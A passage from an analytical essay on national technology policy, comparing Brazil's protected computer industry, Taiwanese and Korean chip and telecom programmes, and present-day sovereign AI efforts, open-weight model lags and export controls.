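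Prices fell faster after Collor was elected. Luzio and Greenstein found that the price of an unchanging machine, in inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency, fell by 6.6 per cent a quarter before his election and 9.4 per cent a quarter after it. Firms had evidently been able to cut prices sooner and had not needed to. But according to Beck, the industry's sales fell by 32 per cent, its employment by 30 per cent and its investment in research by 67 per cent between 1989 and 1992, during a severe recession.

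### Engineers and cash machines

The reserve failed the Mill test for most of the industry. Only Itautec, which belonged to the banking group Itaú, became a lasting success on its own terms, making machines and software for banks. Its parent was a guaranteed first customer with demanding requirements. By 2001 Itautec was exporting cash machines to the United States and Europe. When IBM, Microsoft and Intel wanted partners in Brazil, it was strong enough to bargain with them, while most other Brazilian firms ended up as minority partners in their own joint ventures.

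Defenders of the policy also point to the growth in skilled jobs. The industry employed just over 4,000 university graduates in 1979 and about 24,000 in 1989. In 1986 Brazilian firms had about ten times as many graduates in product development, relative to sales, as foreign firms. Many of the graduates would have found work in an open market too, but probably in sales jobs. Very roughly, if the buyers' loss between 1984 and 1988 had paid for those 20,000 extra graduate jobs and nothing else, each job would have cost between $22,000 and $36,000, depending on which of the two estimates of the loss is used. A government could have trained many engineers with that money without making everybody's computers worse. Luzio and Greenstein suggest direct research subsidies as a cheaper approach.

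Technical success did not guarantee sales. Cobra had 50 engineers spend six years writing its own version of the Unix operating system, at a cost of $20 million. The system passed international certification in 1989, but Cobra dropped it soon afterwards because it did not sell. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, called Brazil one of the world's major makers of microcomputers. That was true of the number produced, but high output is weak evidence that buyers would have picked these machines if given a choice.

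### India and the wider record

India adopted a similar policy but abandoned it earlier. In the 1970s the government relied mainly on a state company, the Electronics Corporation of India, to design and build computers. In 1978, the year IBM left, the government allowed private firms to make minicomputers. Companies such as HCL built machines around imported microprocessors and soon overtook the state company. A new policy in November 1984 cut import duties and let firms expand more freely. Prices fell and production rose, though much of the new output was assembled from imported parts. Marques counts both the Indian and Brazilian efforts as attempts that failed within some years.

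That verdict is fair for India's computer makers but too harsh for the country as a whole. HCL and Wipro both made computers behind trade barriers and later grew large in software and services, which relied on engineers and needed few imported components. The government had not planned this when it set out to build computers. The opening of the market in 1984 may have helped, because it came early enough for firms to change direction while foreign companies were still arriving.

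Many developing countries tried import substitution in industries such as textiles, steel and cars. *The Rise and Fall of Import Substitution* (Irwin, 2021) finds that economists who recommended it in the 1950s were cautious from the start, and that some of them were among the first to doubt it when they saw the results. By the mid-1960s disappointment was widespread. *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth* (Irwin, 2019), a review, concludes that opening to trade has raised growth on average, with large differences between countries. This average does not show whether a particular industry would have passed the Mill–Bastable test, but it suggests that most of the protected industries did not.

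The policy also tended to shift dependence from imported goods to the imported machinery and materials needed to make them. Prebisch had warned that raw-material exports would still have to pay for machinery. A country that stops importing shirts has to import looms, spare parts and dyes. It can postpone buying shirts in a bad year, but if it cannot pay for spare parts, its factories stop. After Brazil suspended payments on its foreign debt in early 1987, supplies of imported components were held up, and Beck reports that many computer factories came to a standstill. Brazilian firms made most of the parts of their computers by then, but still imported the processors and memory chips. By 1999 and 2000, components made up more than 60 per cent of the value of the industry's imports.

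### National AI models

Sovereign AI programmes also aim to replace an import with a domestic product. Most governments have so far used subsidies, cheap computing power and public contracts, and have left their citizens free to use foreign models, so these programmes cost users much less than Brazil's reserve did.

| Country | Money | Models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission; more than $5.5 billion raised by the sector since 2024 | Sarvam, BharatGen | 38,000 in the mission's facility in early 2026, all from American firms |
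| United Arab Emirates | A reported $148 billion at home and abroad since the start of 2024 | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | American, under Washington's export controls |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($390 million) for a competition between developers | Models from LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and others | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 |
| France | €109 billion of investment announced in 2025, mostly private and much of it foreign | Mistral | Nvidia; 18,000 planned for Mistral's first large data centre |

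The sums are not comparable, because Korea's pays for models while the Emirati figure includes investments in other countries. The last column varies least. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a finding that Nvidia alone supplied the chips for 52 per cent of the AI infrastructure projects that one American research centre tracked worldwide. India's factories and data centres are to AI what looms were to textiles, and a country that stops paying for an American model begins buying processors from an American chip designer. The change still has some value, because chips that are already installed keep working if the supply is cut off.

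India's programme concentrates on what foreign developers neglect. Sarvam's models are meant to cover all 22 of the country's official languages, in speech as well as text. Joshi describes their use in schools and in health care, where rural patients can book appointments and get medical advice through WhatsApp. The largest model Sarvam presented at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had 105 billion parameters, about 4% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Size is only a crude guide to ability, and a clinic booking system does not need a frontier model.

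The Emirates have far more money and a smaller pool of engineers. They publish several models, with an emphasis on Arabic. The first version of K2 Think, released in September 2025, adapted a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, though its developers trained their own base model for a later version. The country first tried to use both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration put it under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese companies, and it moved closer to Washington. Joshi concludes that Emirati spending has bought secure access to American technology and some bargaining power, but has also made the country more reliant on the United States.

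South Korea set the clearest standard. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them computing power and data, and told them to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages, a contest that Brazil's firms had not faced. In January 2026 it eliminated two of the five, including the internet company Naver, which had used components of Alibaba's model in its own. Korean officials had to decide what counted as domestic, as SEI had with the Scopus operating system, and they applied a stricter definition than SEI did.

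The 95 per cent target rises as the leader advances. Suppose a national laboratory has a tenth of the leader's computing power for training, and the leader triples its own every year. To stay at a tenth, the laboratory would need 81 times as much after four years. Even if it quadrupled its computing power every year, it would take about eight years to catch up. The figures are invented, but they show why funding that looks generous in the first year may buy very little in the fourth.

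France comes closest to meeting Mill's condition, because Mistral is a private company that sells to customers abroad. The Dutch machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025. Mistral's customers choose it partly because it is European, and that preference can keep a company in business for a long time even if its products are not the best. This does not settle whether French taxpayers or ministries should pay extra for Mistral's products.

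### When a government makes its own offices buy local

Requiring officials to use the national model can cost as much as a subsidy if the model is worse. A subsidy appears in the budget, where parliament can compare it with other uses of the money, but this cost does not. Suppose 500,000 civil servants cost $40,000 a year each, and they are 2 per cent less productive with the national model than they would be with the foreign one. The loss is $400 million a year, about what Korea set aside for its whole competition.

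Brazil's experience suggests that staff who find the approved tool inferior will use a foreign one on their own phones. The ministry will then have paid for a domestic model and still lost control of its documents. The risk is smaller where the domestic model is good enough for the task, as with translation or simple summaries. A sensible rule would reserve particular tasks, such as work on secret files, for the domestic model and leave the rest open.

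### Insurance, languages and skills

Supporters of national models reply that a market test does not measure most of what the programmes are for. They argue that a programme, like a fire brigade, may be worth having even if it loses money every year.

The value of a national model as insurance against a cut-off depends on the alternatives. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost the country $20 billion, and that a national model would prevent 60 per cent of the damage. With no alternative, the model would be worth $240 million a year. But if a free open-weight model, downloaded in advance, could prevent 50 per cent of the damage at almost no cost, the national model would add only 10 percentage points, worth $40 million a year. The case for a national model is stronger if the government expects Chinese developers to stop publishing their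 weights, or does not trust their models with sensitive work. Both are possible, and much of the disagreement over national models is about how likely they are.

Countries can also share the premium. Under an agreement announced in February 2026, the Emirati company G42 and the American chip designer Cerebras are to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and under Indian data rules. Joshi presents this as "managed interdependence", a realistic middle course between self-sufficiency and reliance on one superpower. India gains computing power inside its borders, but the chips are still American and its new partner's interests may change. G42 reportedly wants to own and operate such facilities for several governments, which would make them dependent on it as well.

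Language coverage is the most persuasive of the public benefits, because a company has little reason to collect speech in a language whose speakers cannot pay much. A government can fix this without building a model, by paying for recordings, texts and tests in the neglected languages and giving them to every developer, including foreign ones. A good collection of recorded speech will still be useful for training new models after this year's go out of date. Joshi notes that only a few countries are investing in national datasets.

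Skills come closest to what Mill had in mind, since a company that trains engineers cannot stop them from leaving. Brazil shows that this benefit can be large and can outlast the firms that provided it. But Luzio and Greenstein report that many engineers lost their jobs after 1990, and that those who stayed often became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. A government that pays for a national model mainly to train people therefore needs to know who will employ them in research and engineering if the model fails.

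## Building the ability to absorb and improve foreign technology

Engineers who have mastered one foreign technology usually find the next one easier. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) named this advantage and defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. The idea also helps to explain why countries that bought similar licences ended up with very different industries.

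### Why the same licence teaches some firms more than others

People learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A company also needs people who can pass outside knowledge on, and colleagues who know enough to follow them. Its research therefore does two jobs: it produces new knowledge, and it keeps the company able to understand what others have found. For a firm that buys a licence, their model simplifies to

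K = M + γ × L

A firm learns from its own research and from the technology it licenses, and the more it learns from its research, the larger the share of the licensed knowledge it absorbs. Suppose two firms pay the same royalty for a licence containing 100 units of knowledge. One learns 5 units from its own research, and might absorb a tenth of the licensed knowledge and learn 15 units in all. The other learns 20 units from its own research, and might absorb seven tenths and learn 90 in all.

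A firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to learn or poorly suited to the firm's needs. Research also builds on earlier research, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It no longer notices which developments are important, and returning costs more each year. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could solve this quickly by hiring consultants or buying another company, because much of the knowledge it needs concerns its own routines. UNCTAD reported in 1995 that a group of government experts had similarly concluded that gaining technological capability was not "instantaneous, costless or automatic" for countries.

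Firms that caught up generally bought a foreign product or process, learned to operate it, copied it, improved it and finally designed their own. The clauses that the Andean secretariat found in licences mostly obstructed copying, improving and designing. A factory barred from doing research or making similar products can become very good at operating someone else's process without progressing any further.

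Taiwan and Brazil offer a rough comparison because the American electronics company RCA trained engineers from both. In Taiwan Today's *Veteran tells story of Taiwan’s semiconductor industry* (2010), the engineer Chintay Shih recalls that when he was training at RCA's chip plant in Findlay, Ohio, in 1976, Brazilian engineers were there under a similar arrangement. Taiwan's project created an industry, while Brazil's failed. Shih credits Taiwan's supply of talent, sound policy and good conditions for business, though he helped to run Taiwan's project and is not a neutral judge.

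### Taiwan's chip licence of 1976

The Taiwanese government wanted to move beyond cheap exports such as shoes and umbrellas. It committed $10 million over four years and gave the job to the state-sponsored Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which it had created in 1973. Business Next, a Taiwanese business publication, reports that officials had first looked at why technology transfers failed. The usual reasons were too little research, too little support after the transfer and untrained staff.

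On 5 March 1976, ITRI signed an agreement with RCA to buy a process that made chip features 7.5 microns wide, when leading American firms had reached 3 microns. But its chips used little power, which suited electronic watches, and Taiwan already had an industry that packaged imported chips. Huang (2024), in *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan*, explains that the government's advisers, mostly Chinese-American engineers, insisted on learning the entire process instead of buying a ready-made factory. ITRI sent 19 engineers to RCA in April, and more than thirty in total, to learn design, manufacturing, testing and packaging. According to the financial site Futu, citing the book *The New Argonauts*, RCA also agreed to buy some of the new plant's wafers.

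By the end of 1977, ITRI's plant was producing chips for watches and musical greeting cards. More than 70 per cent of its chips worked, a better rate than in RCA's own plants. Some critics thought the state should support research and leave manufacturing to companies. In response, ITRI turned part of the plant's team and technology into a company, United Microelectronics, in 1980, and later let most of the remaining engineers leave for private firms. The National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute* counts 162 formal spin-offs by 2012. But only about three in ten of the spin-offs that ITRI's investment arm financed were succeeding, and a national biotechnology drive that began in 1982 had produced modest results after thirty years.

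The best-known spin-off, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), became one of the chokepoints on which the whole AI industry depends. In the mid-1980s three chip-design firms asked the government for money to expand their manufacturing, and it turned them down. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive who had become president of ITRI, recommended a single factory that would make chips for any designer in the world. He invited more than a dozen foreign companies to invest, but only the Dutch firm Philips responded positively. Philips wanted half the company in exchange for its technology. After ITRI showed that it had already mastered some of that technology, Philips settled for 27.5 per cent and paid in cash. TSMC opened in 1987.

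In Vaitsos's terms, ITRI had lowered the ceiling on the price. The Colombian laboratory in the earlier example cost more than it saved because its only use was as a bargaining threat. ITRI's research also trained the people who ran the new factory, so the bargaining advantage added almost no cost.

### Korean telephone exchanges and memory chips

South Korea developed telephone exchanges in a state laboratory and left memory chips to a private company. The laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), brought its TDX digital exchange into use in 1986, and by March 1990 TDX exchanges served more than two million lines. Unlike Brazil's computer makers, ETRI had the advantage of one large, technically competent customer, the state telephone company, which could specify what it wanted and reject what did not work.

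Korea used what it learned from building the TDX exchange when it adopted CDMA, a mobile telephone system from the American firm Qualcomm. ETRI did not want to wait for Qualcomm's blueprints, so it took the top-level design and worked out the detailed design itself. It connected the test system to its latest TDX exchange, and the system carried its first call on 17 April 1994. Few laboratories could have filled in the missing detail without having built an exchange. Qualcomm still earned royalties from Korean phone makers.

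Samsung took a greater commercial risk. Okuyama recounts in *半導体の歴史* ("History of Semiconductors") that its founder, Lee Byung-chull, spent 1982 questioning experts in the United States, Japan and Korea. He decided the plant had to be within an hour of Seoul because the best engineers would not move to the provinces. In March 1983 Samsung announced that it would have a production line for 64-kilobit memory chips within a year. It bought a design from Micron, a small American chipmaker, and produced its first samples that December. The online history *FAB / VOL. II* estimates that Samsung was then about four years behind the leaders, and three years behind with its next chip, in October 1984. Chip prices then collapsed, and Samsung's other businesses had to cover the losses. According to the IMD business-school case study *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (A)*, Samsung became the world's largest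 memory maker within ten years.

Both projects built on experience that Korean firms had gained with simpler products. The firms had assembled television sets for export, then made some of the parts, and only then attempted chips. *The multifaceted evolution of Korean technological capabilities* (Kim, 2004) argues that strong patent protection would have hindered this early learning, because firms learned by taking mature foreign products apart and copying them. Patents became a problem later, when Korean firms began to compete with the companies they had copied. Texas Instruments sued Samsung over memory patents in 1986, and Samsung agreed to pay.

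### Aircraft in Brazil and cars in Malaysia

Brazil's protected computer industry mostly failed, but its aircraft industry was one of the most successful cases of learning from foreign technology. The Brazilian air force opened an engineering school in 1950, with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a research centre alongside it. In 1969 the government created the aircraft company Embraer to build the Bandeirante, a small passenger plane that the centre had already designed and flown. Embraer also made an Italian jet trainer under licence. In 1974 it agreed to assemble light aircraft from the American firm Piper, and the government raised import duties to favour those models. Cessna had sold more small planes in Brazil than Piper but would not accept similar terms.

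Embraer designed its aircraft and bought the engines and much of the electronics abroad, whereas Brazil's computer policy kept trying to replace more imported parts with Brazilian ones. Embraer also had to satisfy foreign regulators and airlines, because the home market was too small. Even so, it nearly collapsed around 1990, and the government sold control to private investors in December 1994. Its 50-seat jet, partly financed by development partners in several countries, rescued it. State support continued after privatisation through subsidised export credit, which the World Trade Organization ruled against in a dispute with Canada. The investors had also acquired a company whose engineers were the product of twenty-five years of state funding.

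Proton in Malaysia and Hyundai in South Korea both relied on Mitsubishi but used its help very differently. Proton, Malaysia's national car company, began in 1983 as a venture between the state, which held 70 per cent, and two Mitsubishi companies. Its first car, the Saga of 1985, was a Mitsubishi model with small changes. Mitsubishi owned a minority share of Hyundai and supplied engine and transmission technology for the Excel, which Hyundai also launched in 1985.

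| | Hyundai | Proton |
|---|---|---|
| Before Mitsubishi | Had assembled Ford cars since 1968 and sold its own model, the Pony, since 1975 | New company |
| Main market | More than 160,000 Excels sold in the United States in 1986 | Malaysia, behind duties that at times exceeded 100 per cent |
| First engine of its own | 1991 | 2004 |
| Later history | One of the world's largest carmakers | Market share fell from over 60 per cent in the 1990s to under 15 per cent in 2016; the Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9 per cent in 2017 |

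Hyundai had learned earlier by getting its technology from several sources. For the Pony, it hired an Italian designer, bought engine technology from Mitsubishi and took other know-how from British and Japanese firms, so its own engineers had to make the parts fit together. Proton received most of its first car from a single source. When the yen rose sharply after 1985, the kits Proton imported from Japan became much more expensive.

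Korea also had a larger population and more engineers, so the comparison does not show that better policy would have made Proton as successful as Hyundai. But Malaysia had given Proton other duties, such as buying from new Malay-owned suppliers, and officials could hardly punish the company for high costs that their own rules had caused. Since 2018 Proton has recovered largely by selling adapted Geely models, so after 35 years it was again buying designs from another company.

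### Export targets and the withdrawal of support

In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the American economist Alice Amsden attributed Korea's success to the conditions it attached to subsidies. Many governments gave firms cheap loans and protection, but in her account Korea's government also demanded measurable results in return, usually exports, and withheld further help from firms that performed badly. For example, when Shinjin, once a bigger carmaker than Hyundai, got into trouble in the 1970s, the government did not rescue it, and its business eventually passed to Daewoo.

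Exports are a useful test of whether a protected firm is competitive, because foreign buyers have no obligation to the government and export figures are much harder to fake than the firm's own assessment of its product. The test works less well if the firm exports at a loss. Suppose a firm borrows $50 million at an interest rate ten percentage points below the market rate, a subsidy of $5 million a year, on condition that it exports $20 million of goods a year. It could lose 10 per cent on every sale abroad, or $2 million, and still be $3 million better off. Hyundai sold its early cars abroad for less than it charged in Korea. Meeting an export target therefore shows competitiveness only if officials also check that the losses are shrinking.

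The threat to withdraw support also has to be credible, and Korea's was not always credible. By the 1980s its largest business groups employed so many people and owed the banks so much that the government found it hard to let them fail. Daewoo, which had inherited Shinjin's car business, did collapse in 1999, but an earlier, smaller failure would have cost less.

### What recent statistical studies found

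Economists long disagreed about whether Korea grew because of its industrial policy or in spite of it. In a 1996 study of 38 Korean industries between 1963 and 1983, Jong-Wha Lee found that trade protection was associated with slower productivity growth, and that tax breaks and cheap credit made no clear difference.

Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) makes a sharper comparison, between the industries targeted by South Korea's heavy industry drive and the rest of its manufacturing before, during and after the drive. President Park Chung-hee began the drive in 1973, partly because he feared that American troops would leave, and it ended soon after his assassination in 1979. The government directed cheap credit to six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. These industries grew much faster than the rest, and their advantage lasted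 after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited. The lasting advantage is the result most relevant to learning, because firms that had depended entirely on cheap loans should have shrunk without them.

Lane's comparison measures the gap between two groups of industries. If a textile firm could not borrow because the money had gone to a shipyard, the shipyard's growth and the textile firm's stagnation would both widen the gap, but the country would gain only the shipyard's growth minus the growth the textile firm lost. The results therefore show that the policy changed what Korea could make, but not that it was worth the cost.

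*From Adoption to Innovation* (2024), by Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim, uses records of Korean firms' contracts with foreign sellers to study what kind of technology a government should support. Firms that were far behind the seller gained most from a licence and paid lower fees. As they caught up, the gains shrank and the fees rose, because the seller was now strengthening a competitor. This raises the minimum price in Vaitsos's calculation. If a $50,000 adaptation also creates a rival that will take $2 million of the seller's profits, the seller will accept no less than $2.05 million. In their model, the best policy subsidises buying foreign technology at first and shifts towards domestic research as the gap closes. Korea's policy followed roughly that order.

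China tried to make foreign companies share their knowledge. For decades, a foreign carmaker could build cars there only in a joint venture in which it held no more than half the shares. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2025), by Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li, uses detailed customer surveys of car quality to test the policy. It finds that knowledge did pass from joint ventures to their Chinese parents. For example, if a joint venture's cars had especially good engines but ordinary interiors, its Chinese parent's own-brand cars also tended to improve more in engines than in interiors. But the ownership link accounted for only about 8 per cent of the improvement in these parents' cars between 2001 and 2014.

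Other Chinese carmakers learned too, from workers who changed jobs and from parts suppliers that served both foreign and domestic firms. The study compares joint ventures with a scenario in which foreign carmakers operated in China without compulsory partners, so the presence of foreign firms may still have been important. Its results suggest that a government can get most of the benefit by having foreign firms hire and buy locally. China lifted its limit on foreign ownership of passenger carmakers in 2022.

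### Korea's reactor dispute with Westinghouse

A country can master the technology it licenses and still find that the licensor has a say in what it sells. In 1987 Korea chose the American company Combustion Engineering to supply the design for two nuclear reactors and teach Korean engineers to design more. Korean firms went on to build a series of reactors at home and develop a larger model, the APR1400. In 2009 they won a contract to build four of these in the United Arab Emirates. By then Westinghouse had acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business.

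In October 2022, while Korea was competing for orders in Europe, Westinghouse sued in Washington, claiming that the APR1400 contained its technology and that Korea therefore needed American permission to export it. A judge dismissed the case in 2023 because only the government could enforce the export rules, but a separate arbitration over the licence continued. The Czech Republic chose the Korean bid for two reactors in July 2024. The companies settled on confidential terms in January 2025, and the Czech contract followed in June.

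Korean newspapers reported the terms in August. For fifty years, for each reactor it exported, the Korean side would buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it a licence fee of $175 million. It would also leave North America and most of the European Union to Westinghouse. On those figures, Westinghouse would receive $1.65 billion from the two Czech reactors, about 9 per cent of the contract price, most of it for goods and services.

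The failed UN code would have discouraged some of this. According to UNCTAD, the fourteen practices it covered included restrictions that continued after an agreement expired and payments that continued after the seller's rights expired. Korea's licence did serve its domestic purpose, since Korean utilities can build and run their own reactors. But Korean engineers could export them only on terms accepted by the successor to the company that first taught them.

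### What a country learns from running AI models

AI users can stop at any of the stages that the older industries went through, and most stop at the first.

| How engineers use the model | What they practise | After a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Call it over the internet | Writing instructions, testing answers, building software around it | The software remains; the model does not |
| Run a downloaded copy | Operating chips, spreading a large model over many machines, serving users cheaply | The model keeps working |
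| Adapt it by further training | Collecting examples, and checking whether training has helped or done damage | They can go on adapting it |
| Distil it into a smaller model | Designing training data and training small models | They keep the small model |
| Train a new one from nothing | All of this, as well as preparing huge data sets and managing long training runs | They can train another if they have the chips |

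Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In its original form, engineers adjust the smaller model, the "student", to match the probabilities that the larger one, the "teacher", gives to each possible next word. They try to reduce

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum covers every word. If the teacher gives 70 per cent to one word and 30 per cent to another, and the student gives 50 per cent to each, D is about 0.08. D is zero when the two agree. Anyone who has downloaded a model can read all its probabilities. A customer who calls a closed model over the internet usually sees only the words it chose, so distilling it takes more examples. It also normally breaches terms such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, explicitly allowed distillation when it published its reasoning model R1 in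 January 2025.

Researchers at Berkeley warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but did not gain its knowledge. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers got much better results with their s1 model. They started with an open model that Alibaba had already paid to train, and trained it further on 1,000 worked problems whose solutions came from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 outperformed one of OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition mathematics. The two findings are consistent if a model must already know most of a subject to benefit from this kind of training, as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected.

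Distillation is a cheap way to get a useful model, but it teaches developers only some of what they need to make one. A team that builds a model like s1 learns a lot about choosing examples but very little about the months-long training run that produced Alibaba's model.

Taiwan's engineers could also earn money while they were behind, because watchmakers bought chips made with older technology. A national AI laboratory whose general model is a year out of date has almost nothing to sell, since anyone can download an equally good one for free. It is more likely to find paying customers for a model adapted to its country's tax law or hospital records. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) warns that a state that uses open technology without people who can modify or audit it risks "passive dependency".

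### How far open-weight models lag

The value of this approach depends on how good the downloadable, or open-weight, models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they trail closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a capability index.

| Model | Lag when the weights came out |
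|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By then open models' lag behind closed ones had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without anyone publishing better weights. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and another of its estimates is three months.

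These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions were public and eight to ten months on those whose questions were secret. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their strongest models, so public indexes can't score them.

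The gap also varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of Kimi K3's hacking ability by British and American government institutes. A complete break-in to the simulated company network took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance. Even so, the results suggest the best closed models still have a substantial lead in security work.

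Most public bodies add more to the lag through their own delays than developers do. Suppose a ministry starts testing a model on the day its weights come out, when the model is 64 days behind. Testing and installation take 90 days, and the ministry then uses the model for a year. The model is 154 days behind when it enters service and 519 days behind when it is retired, an average of about eleven months. Replacing the model every four months would cut the average to about seven months, but a ministry can do that only if it has its own tests and staff who can run them.

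### Dependence on Chinese releases

Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in them. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the best closed models in early December, almost twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, a middle power would fall about three months further behind at first, and more each month if no one replaced them.

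Developers decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. For those twelve days it was a closed service, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed it as proprietary. Moonshot released the weights as promised, though it had no obligation to promise them. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but has sold Qwen3-Max, the largest of the 2025 generation, only as a service.

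Developers probably publish weights partly because customers abroad would hesitate to send data to a Chinese company, and partly because a follower needs a way to attract users. Both reasons weaken as a developer approaches the frontier and could charge for access. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On that view, open developers will remain followers and keep a follower's reasons to publish.

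A developer cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, but the licence can limit what users do with them. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its licence gave no rights in the models to people and companies based in the European Union. This is a stricter form of the territorial clause in the Andean contracts, because it closes the home market as well as the export market. Moonshot or DeepSeek could put a similar restriction in the licence for a future model.

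Chatham House judges relying on foreign open models to be significantly better than relying on foreign closed ones, although a state that has downloaded a model has no influence over what its developer publishes next. As a modest precaution, a state could keep tested copies of several models from different countries, along with the software that runs them, and practise switching between them.

### Researchers who leave and return

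All the successful cases depended on people who had worked abroad. Pan Wen-yuan, a former RCA employee, planned Taiwan's project, and Morris Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. Samsung hired Korean engineers from American chip firms. They went home because they had well-funded work to do there.

Taiwan also used conscription to keep talent. The National Academies' study of ITRI reports that the defence ministry assigned the institute 400 conscripts a year, mostly graduates of the best universities, who worked there for at least four years instead of serving on active duty.

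DeepMind is the usual warning for AI. It developed within Britain's research system, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House blames the sale for a steady movement of British researchers to the United States, and from universities into companies. But DeepMind kept its headquarters in London, and the people it trains can take their skills elsewhere. In 2023, one former DeepMind researcher and two from Meta's Paris laboratory founded Mistral. Chinese carmakers learned from foreign ones in much the same way.

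A foreign laboratory can therefore add to a country's absorptive capacity even if it is run from California, provided that its staff are free to leave. Contract terms that forbid employees to join competitors would prevent this, but a host government can limit such terms through its labour law. Staff who leave also need funding and chips to train large models locally. Mistral's founders raised more than €100 million within weeks of starting, but in a country without such funding or chips, researchers who want to train large models will probably do so elsewhere.

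A country can build a leading AI team mostly at home. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. China has many more engineers than any middle power, but its universities had also spent decades learning from foreign research before DeepSeek existed.

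## Supplier refusals and export controls

A country can learn from foreign technology only while someone will sell it. Companies refuse sales for commercial reasons, as IBM long did with its patents, but the most consequential refusals have come from governments that feared how a buyer might use the technology. Government refusals are harder to get around because a government can bind every company in its territory and ask other governments to do the same.

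### Lists, licences and supplier groups

Export control usually starts with a list of goods, software and knowledge that worry officials. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad has to apply for a licence. Officials check who the buyer is, what it plans to do with the item and whether it might pass it on. They can refuse the sale or approve it, sometimes with conditions such as later inspections. American rules also apply to the item after it leaves the country, so a firm in Singapore may need the US government's permission to resell an American chip.

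A list is easiest to enforce when it uses a measurable threshold. For AI chips, American officials use

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a performance score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 above which exports to China needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a score of about 2,400. Because companies can design around a threshold, the Commerce Department also sends "is-informed" letters, which tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without having to publish a rule first. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

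One country's refusal achieves little if another country sells the same thing. In Vaitsos's calculation, a second supplier lowers the maximum price a buyer will pay. If all the suppliers refuse together, the buyer can get the thing only by paying to make it at home. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to jointly withhold military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom met in Paris and had no treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own law. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception.

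CoCom depended on every member policing its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, no member can veto another's exports.

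### The non-proliferation bargain

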